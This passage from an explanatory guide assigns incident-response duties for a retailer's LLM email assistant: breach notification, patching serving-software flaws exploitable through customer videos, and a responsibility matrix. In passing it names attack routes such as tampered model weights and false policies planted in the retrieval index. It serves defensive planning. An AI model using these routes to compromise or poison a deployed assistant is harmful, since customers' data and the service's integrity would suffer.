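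The retailer is also responsible for notification. Under the GDPR, it has 72 hours after learning of the breach to inform the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the customer is high, the retailer has to tell her too. These rules may change. On 21 October, EU governments agreed on a position for simplifying data protection and cyber reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but it is not yet law.

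### A critical flaw in the serving software

The host matters much more if the flaw is in the serving software. Suppose the developers of a serving program announce on a Friday evening that a flaw lets attackers run code through a video link. The vLLM flaw described earlier did this by combining error messages that revealed memory addresses with a fault in video-decoding software, according to GitLab. The retailer's customers send videos of damaged goods, so an attack could arrive in an ordinary complaint.

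| Step | Supplier's API | Self-hosting | Third company's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The supplier checks its software and looks for signs of attack | The retailer does both | The host does both |
| Contain | The supplier isolates its servers, and the retailer can stop sending emails | The retailer turns off video or shuts down the server | The host isolates its servers, and the retailer can stop sending emails or change hosts |
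| Repair | The supplier installs the fix and reloads clean weights | The retailer does both | The host does both |
| Notify | The supplier tells the retailer about exposed emails, and the retailer informs the authority and its customers | The retailer informs the authority and its customers | The host tells the retailer about exposed emails, and the retailer informs the authority and its customers |

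When the retailer or a third company runs the server, the model's supplier has no part in the response, because the fault is not in the weights it supplied. But an intruder could have altered the copy in use, so whoever repairs the server has to reload the weights from a verified file.

If an outside host runs the server, the retailer can't start working out which customers to inform until the host reports the breach.

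One benchmark for how quickly to act is the three days that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies in August 2026 to fix a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for running large-scale machine-learning work. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, which had been public since November 2025. Even three days would have been too slow for the LMDeploy flaw described earlier. A fix may also be unavailable initially, as with the LMCache flaw that The Hacker News reported, so containment has to come first.

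A self-hosting retailer could start by turning off video, if that closes the only route to the flaw. If it has to shut down the server for three days, staff will have to answer about 1,000 emails themselves. At four minutes each, that is about 67 hours of work, or roughly two days for five people. Leaving the server running is usually worse than replying late, because an intruder could read about 10,000 emails if the logs go back 30 days, or about 2,300 if the retailer deletes logs after a week.

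If another company hosts the model, the retailer has to decide whether to keep sending it emails without being able to check that the server is safe. A third company may use a well-known program such as vLLM, so the retailer can read the public warning about a flaw and ask the host when it installed the fix. An API supplier may use its own private software, so the retailer might never hear of a flaw unless the supplier reports it. The retailer should already have a way to send emails straight to staff in case it decides to stop using the host.

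### Signs of a bad division

The two events suggest how to find weak entries in a responsibility matrix before an incident does.

A row with no owner is easy to spot, but the list may omit a threat entirely. If the retailer had copied OWASP's 18 rows without additions, it would have assigned nobody to keep false policies out of the index. The retailer can look for such gaps by following one email through the system and asking who protects each place that keeps a copy.

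An entry marked "shared" is a warning sign if it lists no tasks. Under "resource exhaustion: shared", the retailer might assume that the host's limit is enough and never set its own limit for each sender. The entry should list the two limits as separate tasks. CoSAI warns that the response to an incident stalls when nobody is clearly responsible for detecting, containing and repairing it, so each of those tasks also needs a named owner.

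A matrix sometimes assigns a task to someone who lacks the access to do it. For example, it might make the retailer's IT manager responsible for patching a third company's server, which she cannot log in to. The matrix should instead make her responsible for asking that company for proof that it has installed the patch. A matrix copied from the API arrangement might also leave the supplier responsible for filtering emails on the retailer's own server, where the supplier never sees them.

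The same problem can arise inside the retailer if the customer service manager is responsible for turning off refunds at night but only the developers have permission to do it. CoSAI recommends reviewing past incidents to see whether responsibilities were clear. A new assistant has no past incidents, so the manager should try turning off refunds one evening, using her own account.
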